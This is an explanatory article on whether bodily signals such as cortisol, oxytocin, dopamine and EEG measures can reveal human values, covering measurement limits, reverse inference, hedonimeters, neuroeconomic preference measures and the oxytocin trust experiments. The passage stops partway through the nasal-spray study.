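# Whether physiological signals such as hormone levels can reveal human values

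## What bodily signals are, what "values" can mean, and how one is inferred from the other

Physiological signals are measurable changes in the body, such as changes in hormone levels in saliva, muscle tension or the release of chemicals in the brain. Psychologists and neuroscientists use them to study what people feel, want and fear. Human values can mean what matters to people or what ought to matter to them, and whether physiological signals can reveal them is a question for both neuroscience and ethics. Some writers hold that a well-calibrated signal could measure how well a person's life is going, while others hold that no measurement of the body could settle what anyone values.

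Bodily signals are appealing partly because people do not always report their own states accurately. Weiss, Elrefaay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biomarkers of stress across biological systems* that people answering stress questionnaires may understate their stress to meet social expectations, misremember it, or have little ability to observe their own feelings. A hormone level does not depend on memory or candour, but using it to learn about someone's values requires two inferences, one from the measurement to a state of mind and another from that state of mind to a value.

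### Hormones and neurotransmitters

A hormone is a chemical released into the blood that acts on distant organs. A neurotransmitter carries signals between nerve cells across a microscopic gap. According to *An Overview of the Endocrine System*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter, a neurotransmitter acts almost at once, briefly, and on adjacent cells, while a hormone may take seconds to days to act. Adrenaline is a fast hormone because nerves trigger its release. When the nervous system detects danger, it stimulates the adrenal glands, and the adrenaline they release takes effect within seconds.

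The terms "neurotransmitter" and "hormone" describe what a molecule does, and one molecule can be both. Serotonin is the clearest example. In the brain, it is a neurotransmitter that helps regulate mood and motivation. But cells in the gut make about 90 to 95% of the body's supply (Siebers, Canales-Romero and Fuss, 2026, *The Neurochemical Orchestra of the Runner's High*), and there it works as a hormone that affects digestion, blood vessels and clotting.

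Four other chemicals come up repeatedly in arguments about values. Cortisol is the main human stress hormone. The adrenal glands release it in response to a threat, and it frees energy and dampens the immune system. Oxytocin is a small molecule produced by nerve cells in the hypothalamus. It acts both as a hormone and within the brain, and has roles in birth, nursing and social attachment. Testosterone is a sex hormone made mostly by the testes in men, and in smaller amounts by the ovaries and adrenal glands in women. Psychologists study it mostly in connection with competition and status. Dopamine is a neurotransmitter involved in movement, motivation and learning from reward.

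### What a sample can show, and over what period

The type of sample determines the period a cortisol measurement covers. Blood and saliva give the level at the moment of sampling, and urine gives a total over as much as 24 hours, according to *Establishment of a reference range for hair cortisol using a HPLC-MS/MS method*. Saliva lags a few minutes behind blood because the hormone has to diffuse into it. Hair covers months because cortisol enters the growing shaft and stays there. Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so Weiss and colleagues put the usable record at one to three months, in samples up to three centimetres long. A hair measurement is an average, so it cannot distinguish one very stressful week from a month of mild strain.

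Cortisol levels depend on the time of day. They climb after waking, peak about 30 to 45 minutes later and fall towards bedtime. The normal range in blood is 3 to 23 micrograms per decilitre at eight in the morning and 3 to 13 at four in the afternoon, according to *Cortisol Detection Methods and the Hormone's Role in Evaluating Circadian Rhythm Disruption*, so a value of 18 would be normal at the earlier time but high at the later one. Drawing blood can also raise cortisol, because many people find the needle painful or frightening. Researchers who want to measure a reaction to a particular event therefore tend to take several saliva samples before, during and after it, and compare each person's samples with one another. Weiss and colleagues report that the field has no agreed reference ranges for psychological stress, so researchers have little else to compare the samples with.

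Testosterone is fairly easy to measure. Saliva contains the fraction of the hormone not bound to proteins, and in people not taking testosterone as a medicine, the level in saliva generally follows the level in blood, according to *Alternatives to serum testing for transdermal testosterone monitoring*.

Oxytocin is much harder to measure. Researchers measure it in blood, saliva, urine or the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and the results often disagree. *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers* compared 63 samples and found a correlation of 0.10 between resting levels in saliva and blood, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. *Advances in human oxytocin measurement* (Tabak, Leng and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that found no correlation at rest between blood and spinal fluid. A moderate correlation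 appeared after a stressor, but only in non-human animals. Even two laboratory techniques for measuring oxytocin frequently give unrelated numbers. A study that links "oxytocin" to trust or affection is therefore based on one fluid and one technique, and its result may not apply to oxytocin in the brain.

Dopamine in the blood is an even poorer guide to dopamine in the brain. Dopamine cannot cross the blood-brain barrier, a filter formed by the walls of the brain's blood vessels, so changes in the brain's reward circuits do not directly alter the dopamine level in a blood sample. The dopamine in the sample, about 0.1 nanomoles per litre, comes mainly from the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and other organs, according to *Immunomodulatory Effects Mediated by Dopamine*. A standard meal can change the level of one dopamine derivative in the blood nearly fiftyfold. Measuring dopamine's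 breakdown products does not solve the problem, because muscles, blood vessels and internal organs also make dopamine, as Siebers and colleagues observe. Blood serotonin is a poor guide to the brain for similar reasons. It does not cross the barrier easily, and most of it is inside platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

Researchers observe dopamine in a living human brain either with scanners that track a radioactive tracer or with an electrode placed in the tissue. The electrode method sweeps a voltage up and down very fast and measures the current as dopamine molecules gain and lose electrons. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* reports measurements from five patients, two with Parkinson's disease and three with a tremor disorder, who were already having electrodes implanted as treatment. The patients did a perceptual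 task in the operating theatre while the researchers measured dopamine and serotonin ten times a second. Such measurements are about as direct as human evidence gets, but they come from a handful of people with neurological illness, at one or two points in the brain. The speed of measurement matters because dopamine changes both in brief bursts that go with particular events and in a slow background level, and a method suited to one can miss the other.

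### Four things "values" can mean

The word "values" can mean at least four things, and a signal could be informative about only one of them. For example, a woman who gave up smoking nine days ago might take a cigarette when a colleague offers her one at the end of a bad shift.

Preference here means what a person chooses or would choose among options. In that sense, she preferred the cigarette at that moment, but the same morning she had also chosen to walk past the shop where she used to buy cigarettes.

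Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. The cigarette helps by ending an hour of irritability, but it also makes a return to twenty a day more likely, which on most accounts matters a good deal more. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as health and friendship that benefit people whether or not they want them. How much the relief matters depends on which view is right.

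Her endorsed value is what she stands by on reflection, whether or not she feels drawn to it. If asked while holding a cigarette, she would still say she means to stop. Endorsement and welfare often agree, as they do here, but they can conflict. A ninety-year-old man with a few weeks to live might resolve to die a non-smoker, keep to it, and have a worse few weeks as a result.

The final question is what is in fact right. "She ought not to smoke in the car with her son" is a normative judgement, a claim about what is good or what ought to be done. If it is true, it remains true when she lights up, and many philosophers would say it remains true even if she stops caring about it. Others doubt that such truths exist. The is-ought gap is the long-standing claim that statements of fact alone do not entail statements about what ought to be.

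Suppose she had been wearing a sensor, and some signal jumped when the packet came out. The jump might accompany craving, which would be evidence about what she is going to choose, or equally dread of a relapse, which would be evidence about what she endorses. These two readings point in opposite directions, but the trace would be the same. So someone has to establish which state of mind produced a signal before anyone can say which sort of value it bears on.

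### Reasoning back from the signal

In most laboratory studies, the experimenter creates a mental state, for instance by having people give a speech to a stern panel, and records how the body responds. Reverse inference is reasoning back from a measured bodily signal to the mental state that may have caused it.

Inferring a psychological state from a bodily signal is logically invalid. Cacioppo, Tassinary and Berntson, in *Strong Inference in Psychophysiological Science*, identify the error as affirming the consequent. Even if anxiety makes the heart race, a man whose heart is racing is not necessarily anxious, since he may have just run for a bus. One example in the paper is an observer who judges a person deceptive because the anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, has become active.

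Some signals are better evidence of a mental state than others. In 1990 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary proposed sorting the links between signals and mental states by how specific and how general they are. A link is specific if the signal changes with that state alone (a one-to-one relation) rather than with several states (many-to-one). It is general if it holds across all situations rather than only in certain ones. Combining the two distinctions gives four classes of link.

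| | Holds in a particular context | Holds across contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Several mental states change the signal** | Outcome | Concomitant |
| **Only one mental state changes the signal** | Marker | Invariant |

Richter and Slade (2017), in *Interpretation of Physiological Indicators of Motivation*, illustrate the classes with the corrugator supercilii, the muscle that pulls the eyebrows into a frown. In one experiment, people extended a leg against a load, and the muscle became more active as the task got harder. If harder work means more effort, frowning is at least an outcome of effort. If the same thing happened in mental arithmetic, piano practice and every other kind of exertion, frowning would be a concomitant. To be a marker, it would have to respond only to effort when people do the leg exercise, and to be an invariant, it would have to respond only to effort in every situation.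 It cannot be an invariant, because other work found that the muscle also responds to mood. If mood also affects it during the leg exercise, it is not a marker either.

Only markers and invariants let us infer a state directly from a signal, and a marker does so only in the setting where someone has checked it. The blood glucose test, which Cacioppo and colleagues mention, has the same kind of restriction. It can indicate how well the body controls blood sugar if the patient has fasted, but the same reading after a meal means something different.

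Richter and Slade found no physiological measure that research had shown to be tied exclusively to a single motivational state, even within one context. They thought this was partly because of scientists' incentives. A scientist who studies effort wants to know whether effort changes the signal. Showing that boredom, anger, mindfulness and a dozen other states do not change it is dull and hard to get funded, but without that work nobody knows how specific the signal is. Their review concerns motivation and mostly deals with muscles, hearts and brain waves, so it does not strictly cover hormones, but there is little reason to expect hormones to do better. Tabak and colleagues cite studies in which higher blood oxytocin went with a mother's reward-related brain activity as she looked at pictures of her baby, and others in which it went with stress in the company of strangers, so a raised level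 is compatible with closeness and with something near its opposite. *Social Neuroendocrinology* (2024), a handbook chapter on hormone research, lists "difficult psychological inference" among the method's disadvantages.

A bodily signal that several psychological states can produce, called an outcome, can cause false alarms. Richter and Slade imagine a car that slows down whenever the driver's body indicates distraction. If the signal is only an outcome, the car may also brake when a passenger tells a joke.

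Outcomes and concomitants are still useful. When two theories predict different bodily responses to the same situation, measuring the response can provide evidence against one of them without requiring anyone to infer a person's mental state from it. And if a state reliably produces a signal in some setting but the signal does not appear, the state was probably absent.

A link between a signal and a state also leaves open whether the signal helps produce the state. Cacioppo and colleagues use the example of a house with a heating system and a small light on the thermostat that comes on whenever the heating runs. Both the heater and the light go with changes in temperature, but only disconnecting the heater makes the house cold. A hormone that rises with anxiety could be like either the heater or the light, and only an experiment that changes the hormone can show which. Such an experiment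 does not make the hormone a good gauge of anxiety, however. A warm room is poor evidence that the heating is on, even though heating warms rooms, because sunshine warms them too.

### How much a signal should change one's mind

Between proof and worthlessness there is a large middle ground, and Bayes' rule describes it. The rule gives the probability of a state once a signal has appeared. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, and supposing for simplicity that everyone is either distressed or calm:

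P(distress | rise) = P(rise | distress) × P(distress) ÷ [P(rise | distress) × P(distress) + P(rise | calm) × P(calm)]

The figures that follow are invented, to show how the rule works. Suppose that distress raises cortisol in 70% of cases, that other causes such as exercise raise it in 30% of calm people, and that 20% of the people under study are distressed. Then

P(distress | rise) = 0.70 × 0.20 ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.37

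In a group of 1,000 people, 200 are distressed, and 140 of them show a rise. Of the 800 calm people, 240 show one. So 140 of the 380 rises, or about 37%, come from distressed people. A rise is evidence of distress, since it nearly doubles the probability from the initial 20%, but anyone who inferred distress from every rise would be wrong more often than right. The absence of a rise lowers the probability from 20% to about 10%.

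The 70% and the 37% are easy to confuse. An experiment that induces distress and then measures cortisol gives the 70%, the share of distressed people whose cortisol rises. Someone inferring distress from cortisol needs the 37%, the share of people with raised cortisol who are distressed. An experimenter can correctly report that distress usually raises cortisol even when most people with raised cortisol are calm.

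Changing the invented figures one at a time shows that the inference improves most when other causes of raised cortisol are ruled out. If distress raised cortisol in 100% of cases, the probability that a person with raised cortisol is distressed would increase only to about 45%. If instead the rate of raised cortisol among calm people fell from 30% to 5%, that probability would increase to about 78%. At a rate of 0% it would reach certainty, which is what Cacioppo and Tassinary's one-to-one relation amounts to. Richter and Slade found that the research needed to rule out other causes is missing.

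These numbers depend on the setting, so an inference that works in one setting may not work in another. Among people who are all in severe difficulty, half of whom are distressed, the original rates of 70% and 30% would give someone whose cortisol rises a 70% probability of being distressed. Among people who woke half an hour ago, nearly all have rising cortisol whatever their mood, so a rise would barely change the probability of distress.

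A second signal helps less when its false alarms tend to coincide with those of the first. If heart rate had the same 70% and 30% rates as cortisol, and its false alarms were unrelated to cortisol's, a rise in both would bring the probability to about 58%. The true figure would be lower because a brisk walk, for example, can raise both at once.

Even a perfect signal of distress would not settle what a person values. Suppose the woman who gave up smoking is on her third day without a cigarette, and her cortisol shows beyond doubt that she is distressed. Her distress makes that day worse, so it bears on her welfare, at least in the short run. It may also help predict that she will start smoking again. But it does not show that she would rather smoke again than endure it, since she may have expected a wretched week and decided that quitting was worth it.

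## The view that a calibrated signal can measure welfare or preference

On the most optimistic view, signals from the body or brain can measure a person's welfare or preferences. A researcher picks one thing to measure, such as how pleasant a person's experience is or which of two snacks she would choose, finds a signal that rises and falls with it, and works out what each reading corresponds to. The signal can be imperfect, and nobody has to know why it works. The woman who gave up smoking could be miserable and still glad she quit, but a supporter of this view can reply that measuring misery would still be useful.

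### Edgeworth's hedonimeter

In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine", which he called a hedonimeter, that continually registers how much pleasure a person feels. Its needle would flicker with the passions, hold steady during intellectual work and sink close to zero for hours at a time. If the needle traced a line on a moving sheet, the area under the line between two times would be the person's happiness over that period.

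As a utilitarian, Edgeworth held that the right policy is the one that produces the most total pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) describes his aim as turning utilitarianism into an exact science, founded on evolutionary biology and on psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with the stimuli that cause them. The best-known law of psychophysics, due to Gustav Fechner, makes sensation proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus, so doubling a weight adds the same amount of felt heaviness whether the weight is small or large. Edgeworth modelled people as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions with different capacities for pleasure, which he tied to their place in the order of evolution. A utilitarian who believes this has a reason to give more to the people with the greater capacity. Edgeworth assumed who those people were without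 a working hedonimeter, which might have shown that he was wrong.

Edgeworth also needed a unit to add one person's pleasure to another's. *Happiness fast and slow*, a 2024 essay, recalls that psychophysicists of the time were looking for the smallest increase in pleasure that a person could perceive. Edgeworth counted all such increases as equal, whoever felt them. Even a perfect hedonimeter could not test this, because counting the increases each person feels does not show how their sizes compare between people. It also could not show that pleasure is what ought to be maximised, although some later writers, such as Sam Harris, argue that science can settle moral questions.

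The hedonimeter was supposed to follow "the verdict of consciousness", apart from random errors around the true value. So the machine is accurate to the extent that its readings match what the person feels.

### Adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived the idea a century later. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposed recording how good or bad a person's experience is at each instant and deriving her happiness from the record. The value of an episode is the sum of its moments, each weighted by how long it lasts:

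total = (value of moment 1 × its duration) + (value of moment 2 × its duration) + …

Dividing the total by the length of the period gives an average, which Kahneman called objective happiness. The inputs can be entirely subjective, but the average is "objective" in the sense that a fixed rule combines them, instead of the person looking back and judging the period as a whole.

*Living, and thinking about it*, by Kahneman and Riis, describes an experiment of the kind that made Kahneman distrust judgements made in retrospect. In one trial, people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, people tended to pick the longer one, though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and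 more.

Invented ratings show how the sum and the memory come apart. Suppose people rate each half-minute from 0 (neutral) down to −10.

| | First half-minute | Second | Third | Sum | Average of worst and last moments in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shorter trial** | −8 | −8 | 0 (hand out of the water) | −16 | −8 |
| **Longer trial** | −8 | −8 | −6 | −22 | −7 |

Memory roughly matches the last column. Kahneman and his colleagues found that people rate a past episode by its most intense moment and its end, and that its duration hardly matters. The longer trial is therefore better in memory but worse by the sum. Averages over the same 90 seconds agree with the sum (−5.3 for the shorter trial and −7.3 for the longer). Averages over only the time in the water would be −8 and −7.3, which would wrongly rank the longer trial as better, as memory does.

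The cold-water experiment is a good argument for measuring welfare with a meter. Participants tended to remember the longer trial more favourably and to choose it over the shorter one, so neither their memories nor their choices would reveal its extra pain, but a record of their pain made during the trial would.

Kahneman and Riis list five conditions for measuring welfare in this way. People must report correctly whether a moment is good or bad, they must be able to rank moments by intensity, and their reports must be comparable with other people's. The order of the moments must not matter, and every moment must count equally. The last two are more plausible than they sound. Tennis is less fun after a heavy lunch than before it, but the record already includes that drop in enjoyment. A graduation matters more than an ordinary afternoon, on this account, because people look forward to it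 for months and remember it for years, and those moments are counted too.

These conditions are enough to compare, for example, how much of the day rich and poor people spend below 3 on a six-point scale. Adding up the ratings also requires the step from −8 to −6 to be as large as the step from −2 to 0, which people's rankings of their moments cannot establish.

### A brain measure to correct what people report

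Kahneman thought that the brain continuously evaluates whether things are good or bad, and that these evaluations affect physiology and behaviour. A physiological measure could then replace or correct people's own reports. Kahneman and Riis thought the most promising candidate was a measure developed by the neuroscientist Richard Davidson. It uses the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to compare activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain. More activity on the left was supposed to go with positive feelings and a tendency to approach things.

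Kahneman and Riis wanted to use the measure to find out whether the French are really less happy than Americans. The French report life satisfaction about half a standard deviation lower, a gap as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis found it hard to believe that the average employed Frenchman felt as bad as the average unemployed American. Reports about health gave them another reason for doubt. Across 18 rich Western countries, average self-rated health correlated strongly with life satisfaction (0.85) but hardly at all with adult life expectancy (−0.03). The French rated their health much lower than Americans rated theirs but lived three years longer, so perhaps they just answer surveys more negatively.

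To test this, researchers would record the EEG measure in both countries and ask the same people how satisfied they were. Satisfaction should rise with the measure at about the same rate within each country. But suppose French people with a given reading report 6 out of 10, while Americans with the same reading report 7. Kahneman and Riis would attribute the one-point difference to how the French answer surveys rather than how they feel, and researchers could correct for it.

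The EEG measure has not held up well since then. FORRT's *Emotional stress regulation*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records a 2024 experiment that put people under stress. Their cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and self-rated stress all rose. If the EEG measure tracked momentary feeling, it should have changed too, but it did not in either the new sample or the original one. This result is less damaging to the French comparison, which uses the measure at rest as a sign of lasting disposition, but researchers have also had trouble reproducing the measure's supposed link with depression.

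Kahneman's view of what such a meter would measure also changed. In 1999 he treated life satisfaction as a flawed indicator of objective happiness. He later withdrew this view in work with Riis, arguing that people care deeply about the story of their lives and that their overall evaluations affect what they decide. Life satisfaction does differ from how people feel moment to moment. In a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, who reconstructed the previous day episode by episode, life satisfaction and happiness had a correlation of only 0.38 with how the women had felt during the day. Income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction and 0.05 with enjoyment. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied than married women but felt slightly better during the day. A perfect meter of momentary feeling would have measured something real in these women, but it would have missed a part of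 welfare that many of them may have cared about more.

### One scale for comparing options

A measure of preference has a major advantage over a measure of welfare because researchers can test its predictions by letting people choose.

Such a meter is plausible if the brain compares options on a single common scale. The neuroeconomists Paul Glimcher and Antonio Rangel, who study how brains make economic decisions, have both defended this hypothesis. Someone with ten dollars may have to choose between a sandwich and a cinema ticket, which have little in common. On this hypothesis, her brain represents the value of each in the same internal unit, and she tends to choose the option with the larger value. Kahneman and Riis draw a similar conclusion from the fact that humans and other animals constantly resolve conflicts between approaching something and avoiding it. If the hypothesis is right,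 a researcher who could measure the two values would know which option a person preferred without offering her either.

Consistent choices are not enough to prove the hypothesis, because anyone who ranks all her options consistently behaves as if she were maximising a single number, whatever is going on in her head. Neuroeconomists claim that something in the brain physically corresponds to that number, so they need evidence from brains. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve cell activity. Activity in two areas, one low in the front of the brain and one deep inside it, tends to increase with how much a person values what she is looking at.

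*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) tested whether brain activity can predict people's choices even when it is recorded while they are not choosing anything. People looked at pictures of snack foods in a scanner and only afterwards chose between snacks. The researchers built statistical models that related the choices to the earlier brain activity, then tested the models on choices that had not been used to build them. One test used choices about new items, and another used the choices of new groups of people. The second test is harder because a pattern that indicates liking for crisps in one person may not do so in another. The predictions were accurate enough for the researchers to conclude that the approach is feasible.

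The study claims only feasibility, and snacks are an easy case because anyone can learn which snack a person prefers by offering her two. This also makes the study a useful test, since the researchers could find out when they were wrong. The study could not show how much anybody would enjoy the snacks, because wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems.

### Making honesty pay with a weak signal

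A signal that is only slightly better than guessing can still be useful. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, applied one to public goods, which benefit everybody in a group whether or not they pay. Suppose the residents of a block of flats are considering hiring a security guard, and each will pay in proportion to how much she says the guard is worth to her. Every resident then has a reason to understate that value. If enough of them do, the block will go without a guard who would have been worth the money. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

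An ideal set of rules would have four properties. The group would buy the good whenever its total value exceeded its cost. Each member would do best by telling the truth, whatever the others did. The members' payments would cover the cost exactly, and nobody could expect to lose by taking part. Economists proved in the 1970s that no rules can have all four properties if they rely only on what people report.

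Krajbich and colleagues got around this result by adding a brain signal. Participants in a scanner saw how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, which was either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). They would receive that amount if the group bought the good, at a cost of $5 per member. A pattern-recognition program, or classifier, guessed from each person's brain activity whether her value was low or high. She also reported it herself, truthfully or not. The group bought the good if the reported values, counted as $1 and $9, added up to more than the cost, and in that case each member paid a tax that depended on both her report and the classifier's guess. Krajbich (2011) gives the amounts in his doctoral thesis:

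| | Classifier guesses low | Classifier guesses high |
|---|---|---|
| **She reports low** | She receives $20 | She pays $30 |
| **She reports high** | She pays $16 | She pays $1 |

A final adjustment, equal for every member of the group, makes the payments add up to the cost.

Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time. Before the adjustment, a participant with a high value can expect to pay:

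- 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 if she is honest
- 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 if she reports low

A participant with a low value can expect to pay:

- 0.4 × $30 − 0.6 × $20 = $0 if she is honest
- 0.6 × $16 + 0.4 × $1 = $10 if she reports high

Honesty is cheaper for both participants, even though the classifier is wrong 40% of the time. Let *p* be the classifier's accuracy. A participant with a high value expects to pay 16 − 15*p* dollars if she is honest and 50*p* − 20 if she lies, so honesty is cheaper for her when *p* is above 36/65, or about 55%. For a participant with a low value, honesty is cheaper even when *p* is 50%, which is no better than chance.

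In the experiment, ten participants made 50 decisions each. They reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time. The outcome achieved 93% of the benefit that a planner who knew everyone's values could have produced. The best possible rules without a brain signal would have achieved 23%.

The classifier was right in only 279 of the 500 cases, or 56%. Participants had heard that it was right 60% of the time, and they estimated 64% when the experimenters asked. They got no feedback, so they were honest because of what they believed about the classifier. Its real accuracy still affected what they could expect to pay. In a group of five people, three of them with high values, an honest member with a low value can expect to gain 20 cents under the rules in the thesis if the classifier is right 60% of the time, but to lose 64 cents if it is right 56% of the time.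 The real classifier was therefore accurate enough to make honesty more profitable than lying, but perhaps not accurate enough to guarantee that everyone could expect to benefit.

The method would work with any signal known to carry some information about value, and Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil size or facial muscle activity might be suitable. In Caltech's announcement of the research, Rangel, a co-author, imagined that a government could one day scan a random sample of the people who would benefit from a highway, instead of holding a vote on whether to build it.

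A later study gives reason to doubt that this would work. For *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015), Khaw, Grab, Glimcher and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at proposals for protecting the environment and at three more familiar classes of goods. For the familiar goods, activity in the brain's valuation areas correlated with people's preferences, as in earlier research. For the environmental proposals, a survey asked people how much they would pay, and their answers did not correlate with activity in the valuation areas, either for individuals or for the group as a whole. In some participants, the answers did correlate with activity in a region associated with cognitive control.

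One explanation is that the survey answers were not real preferences. People may say they would pay $50 to protect a wetland because they approve of wetlands, without having weighed it against other uses of the money. Another is that people do value the wetland, but the supposedly common scale does not cover goods of that kind. People's choices would help to decide between these explanations, but people rarely have the chance to buy a wetland or a highway.

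### The objection that economics is about choices

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that brain data cannot refute economic models, because those models predict what people choose and make no claims about what happens in their heads. When economists say that someone gets more utility from tea than from coffee, they mean that this person would choose tea. Gul and Pesendorfer treat welfare in the same way. Standard economics counts an option as better for a person if she would choose it, whether or not it would make her happier. If a scanner indicated that coffee would give her more pleasure, economists would still have no grounds for calling her choice of tea a mistake.

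Neuroeconomists can answer much of this without disputing what economics is about. If the aim is to predict choices, any data that help to predict them are relevant, and Smith and his co-authors recommend using brain data when choice data are missing or limited. Krajbich acknowledges in his thesis that many economists doubt whether a field concerned only with revealed preference can learn anything from the brain, but his experiment provides an even better answer. It addressed the free-rider problem, which is central to economics, and came close to the ideal outcome by using a signal that standard rules ignore. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this and reply that the classifier's guess is just one more observable fact on which a tax can depend, but in that case brain data are useful to economics as they define it.

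The objection works better against the idea that a brain signal could overrule a choice. If a scan predicts that someone will choose tea and they take coffee, a researcher measuring preference must conclude that the prediction was wrong. Kahneman would not treat choice as decisive about welfare, since he thinks people who choose the longer cold-water trial are making a mistake. He judges this by comparing their choice with what they reported while their hands were in the water.

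### The calibration problem

The disagreement over the cold water arises because researchers have to establish which bodily readings go with which amounts of value, and they can check the readings only against what people say and do. Suppose that one team calibrates a brain signal against people's ratings during the cold-water trials, and another calibrates a signal against their choices between trials. Even if both teams do this well, the first signal will rank the shorter trial higher and the second will rank the longer one higher, for the same person. More brain data would not show which signal to use, because the teams were measuring different kinds of value.

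A signal can also reproduce the errors of the measure it is calibrated against. If people understate their distress on questionnaires, a signal that perfectly matches their answers will understate it too.

One reply is that calibration can remove random errors even if it cannot remove systematic ones, and this is correct. Suppose a person's report of her pain is typically off by 2 points on a ten-point scale, in either direction, and a bodily signal is typically off by 4 points, for unrelated reasons. The best way to combine them is to weight each by one over its squared error, which gives the report four times as much weight as the signal. The typical error of the combination is then

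1 ÷ √(1/2² + 1/4²) ≈ 1.8

Combining a report with a signal that has twice the error still reduces the error by about a tenth. With enough data, a signal can become more accurate than any single report used to calibrate it, because random errors in hundreds of reports largely cancel out. But if everybody understates their pain by one point, the calibrated signal will also read one point too low, and combining it with the reports will not correct this.

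The French comparison is an ingenious attempt to correct an error of this second kind. If all French people answer surveys gloomily, comparisons among them are unaffected. Researchers can therefore calibrate the signal against survey answers within each country, then use the signal instead of those answers to compare the two countries. But they have to assume that a given reading goes with the same feeling in France as in America. They cannot check this by asking people how they feel, because the French answers may be biased. If something else shifted the signal in one country, such as more widespread use of some medication, the correction would introduce a new error.

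Supporters of the meter view can point out that thermometers once raised a similar difficulty. People first judged heat by touch, and nobody would have trusted a thermometer that disagreed with touch in obvious cases. Yet people now trust thermometers over touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in hot water, and everyone accepts that the water has one temperature. People came to trust thermometers this much because the readings agreed with one another and with facts that do not depend on touch, such as the steady temperature of melting ice.

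We could gain some reason to trust signals of welfare in the same way. In the 2024 stress experiment, the EEG measure did not match the other signs of stress, which is a good reason to distrust it. But agreement between bodily signals is weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers. Exercise can raise several of the signals at once, and nobody has found a situation that reliably produces the same amount of pleasure in everyone, as melting ice reliably produces the same temperature.

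A calibrated signal could be especially useful when people have a reason to lie, because researchers can calibrate it on people who have no such reason and then use it on people who do. Krajbich and colleagues had an even better standard than honest reports, since they had assigned the values themselves and so knew whether each classification was right. The government in Rangel's example could not assign people's values for a highway, so it would have to calibrate its scanners on other goods. The wetland results suggest that this calibration might not carry over to the highway.

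The same difficulty arises with people who cannot answer, such as newborn babies and patients with advanced dementia. Researchers would have to calibrate a meter for them on people who can speak, and its readings might mean something different in a much younger body or a badly damaged brain. Some checks are still possible. Suppose a signal that tracks reported pain in adults also rises in newborns when a nurse pricks their heels for a blood test, and falls after pain relief. The nurse could not conclude that a reading of 6 means as much pain in a baby as in an adult. But she would have better grounds than a guess for thinking the baby was in pain, and that may be enough for her to decide whether to give relief.

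## The view that hormones are the source of moral values, or that the body has values of its own

People who want to measure welfare or preference use bodily signals only as indicators, because the signals correlate with pleasure or choice. Two other views give the body a larger role. One holds that morality grows out of the brain chemistry that attaches mammals to their young, so a hormone such as oxytocin is close to the source of moral values. The other holds that organs and regulatory systems have goals of their own, and that these goals count as values even if the person is unaware of them.

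### Attachment and the "moral molecule"

The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces morality to attachment in her 2011 book *Braintrust*. She starts with the circuits that make every animal look after itself by finding food, keeping warm and avoiding injury. In mammals, she argues, evolution modified these circuits so that a mother looks after her offspring too, and suffers when they are in danger or out of reach. Oxytocin was central to this change. In some species this care came to include mates and relatives, and in humans it can include friends and strangers.

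Churchland treats caring as only one part of morality. People also have to recognise what others feel and intend, solve the problems that come from living together, and learn the practices of their group. A rule about sharing water in a drought, for example, solves a practical problem. People keep to it because they learned it as children and because they care about their neighbours, or at least about what the neighbours think of them. Oxytocin may help explain why they care, but nobody could work out the rule from it.

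The economist Paul Zak calls oxytocin "the moral molecule", which is also the title of his 2012 book. In his view, being trusted makes a person's brain release oxytocin, which makes that person more generous and trustworthy in return. If he is right, a blood sample could reveal something about a person's moral motives.

Much of the evidence comes from the trust game, which two strangers play for real money without learning each other's identity. In a common version, each player starts with 12 units. The investor can send some or all of theirs to the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever is sent. The trustee can then return any amount or nothing. If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee has 48 and can return 24, which leaves both players with twice what they started with. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

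Zak, Kurzban and Matzner measured oxytocin in the blood of 96 players for *Oxytocin is associated with human trustworthiness* (2005). Oxytocin was higher in people who received money that a partner had chosen to send than in people who received the same amount without a partner choosing to send it. Recipients with more oxytocin also tended to return somewhat more money, but senders with more oxytocin did not send more.

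### The nasal-spray experiment

Researchers also gave people oxytocin to test whether the hormone itself changes behaviour. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs, Zak and colleagues (2005) gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play the trust game 50 minutes later. The 29 investors on oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 units, compared with 8.1 for the 29 on the placebo. Thirteen investors in the oxytocin group sent the maximum amount, compared with six in the placebo group.

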